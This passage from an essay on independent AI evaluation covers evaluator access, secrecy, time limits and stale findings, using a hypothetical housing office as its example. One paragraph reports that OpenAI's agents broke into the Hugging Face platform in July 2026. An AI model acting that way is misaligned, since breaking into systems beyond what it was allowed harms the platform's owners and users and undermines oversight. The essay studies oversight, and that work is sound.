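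Anthropic keeps customer data away from METR, and OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use rather than on customers' use. These limits protect the people whose files the housing office sends to a model, but they also mean that an evaluator at the developer couldn't find out how office B treats the model's results. Someone would have to be in the office to observe that.

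Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel isn't perfect. One difference is that regulators send the bank examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The ministry could avoid this problem at the housing offices by sending its own examiners at public expense.

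#### What this evidence costs

Looking closely at how people work is intrusive. Officers may resent hidden tests, and an examiner who watches them read files will see applicants' debts and illnesses. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. They note that reliable lie detection would make interviews more convincing, but don't recommend developing it because it could be abused.

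Between states, secrecy is the larger obstacle. Harack and colleagues write that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance seems to make a state less secure, and they call this trade-off the central political challenge for some agreements on AI. An army that let inspectors watch its officers approve targets would reveal how it fights. Companies have a milder version of this problem, since details that help an evaluator judge a risk may also help a competitor.

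Evaluators also have limited time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. (Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI.) Three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers were open about this, so readers can allow for it. But like the officers in office C, they had more material than they could read and had AI available to summarise it.

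The findings also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues want a new review whenever an updated model replaces the one assessed, and continued monitoring of incidents and real-world use. A housing office can change without a new model. If two of the five officers in office C leave and nobody replaces them, the time available for each case falls from 63 seconds to 38, while the weights, configuration and log format stay as the examiner approved them.
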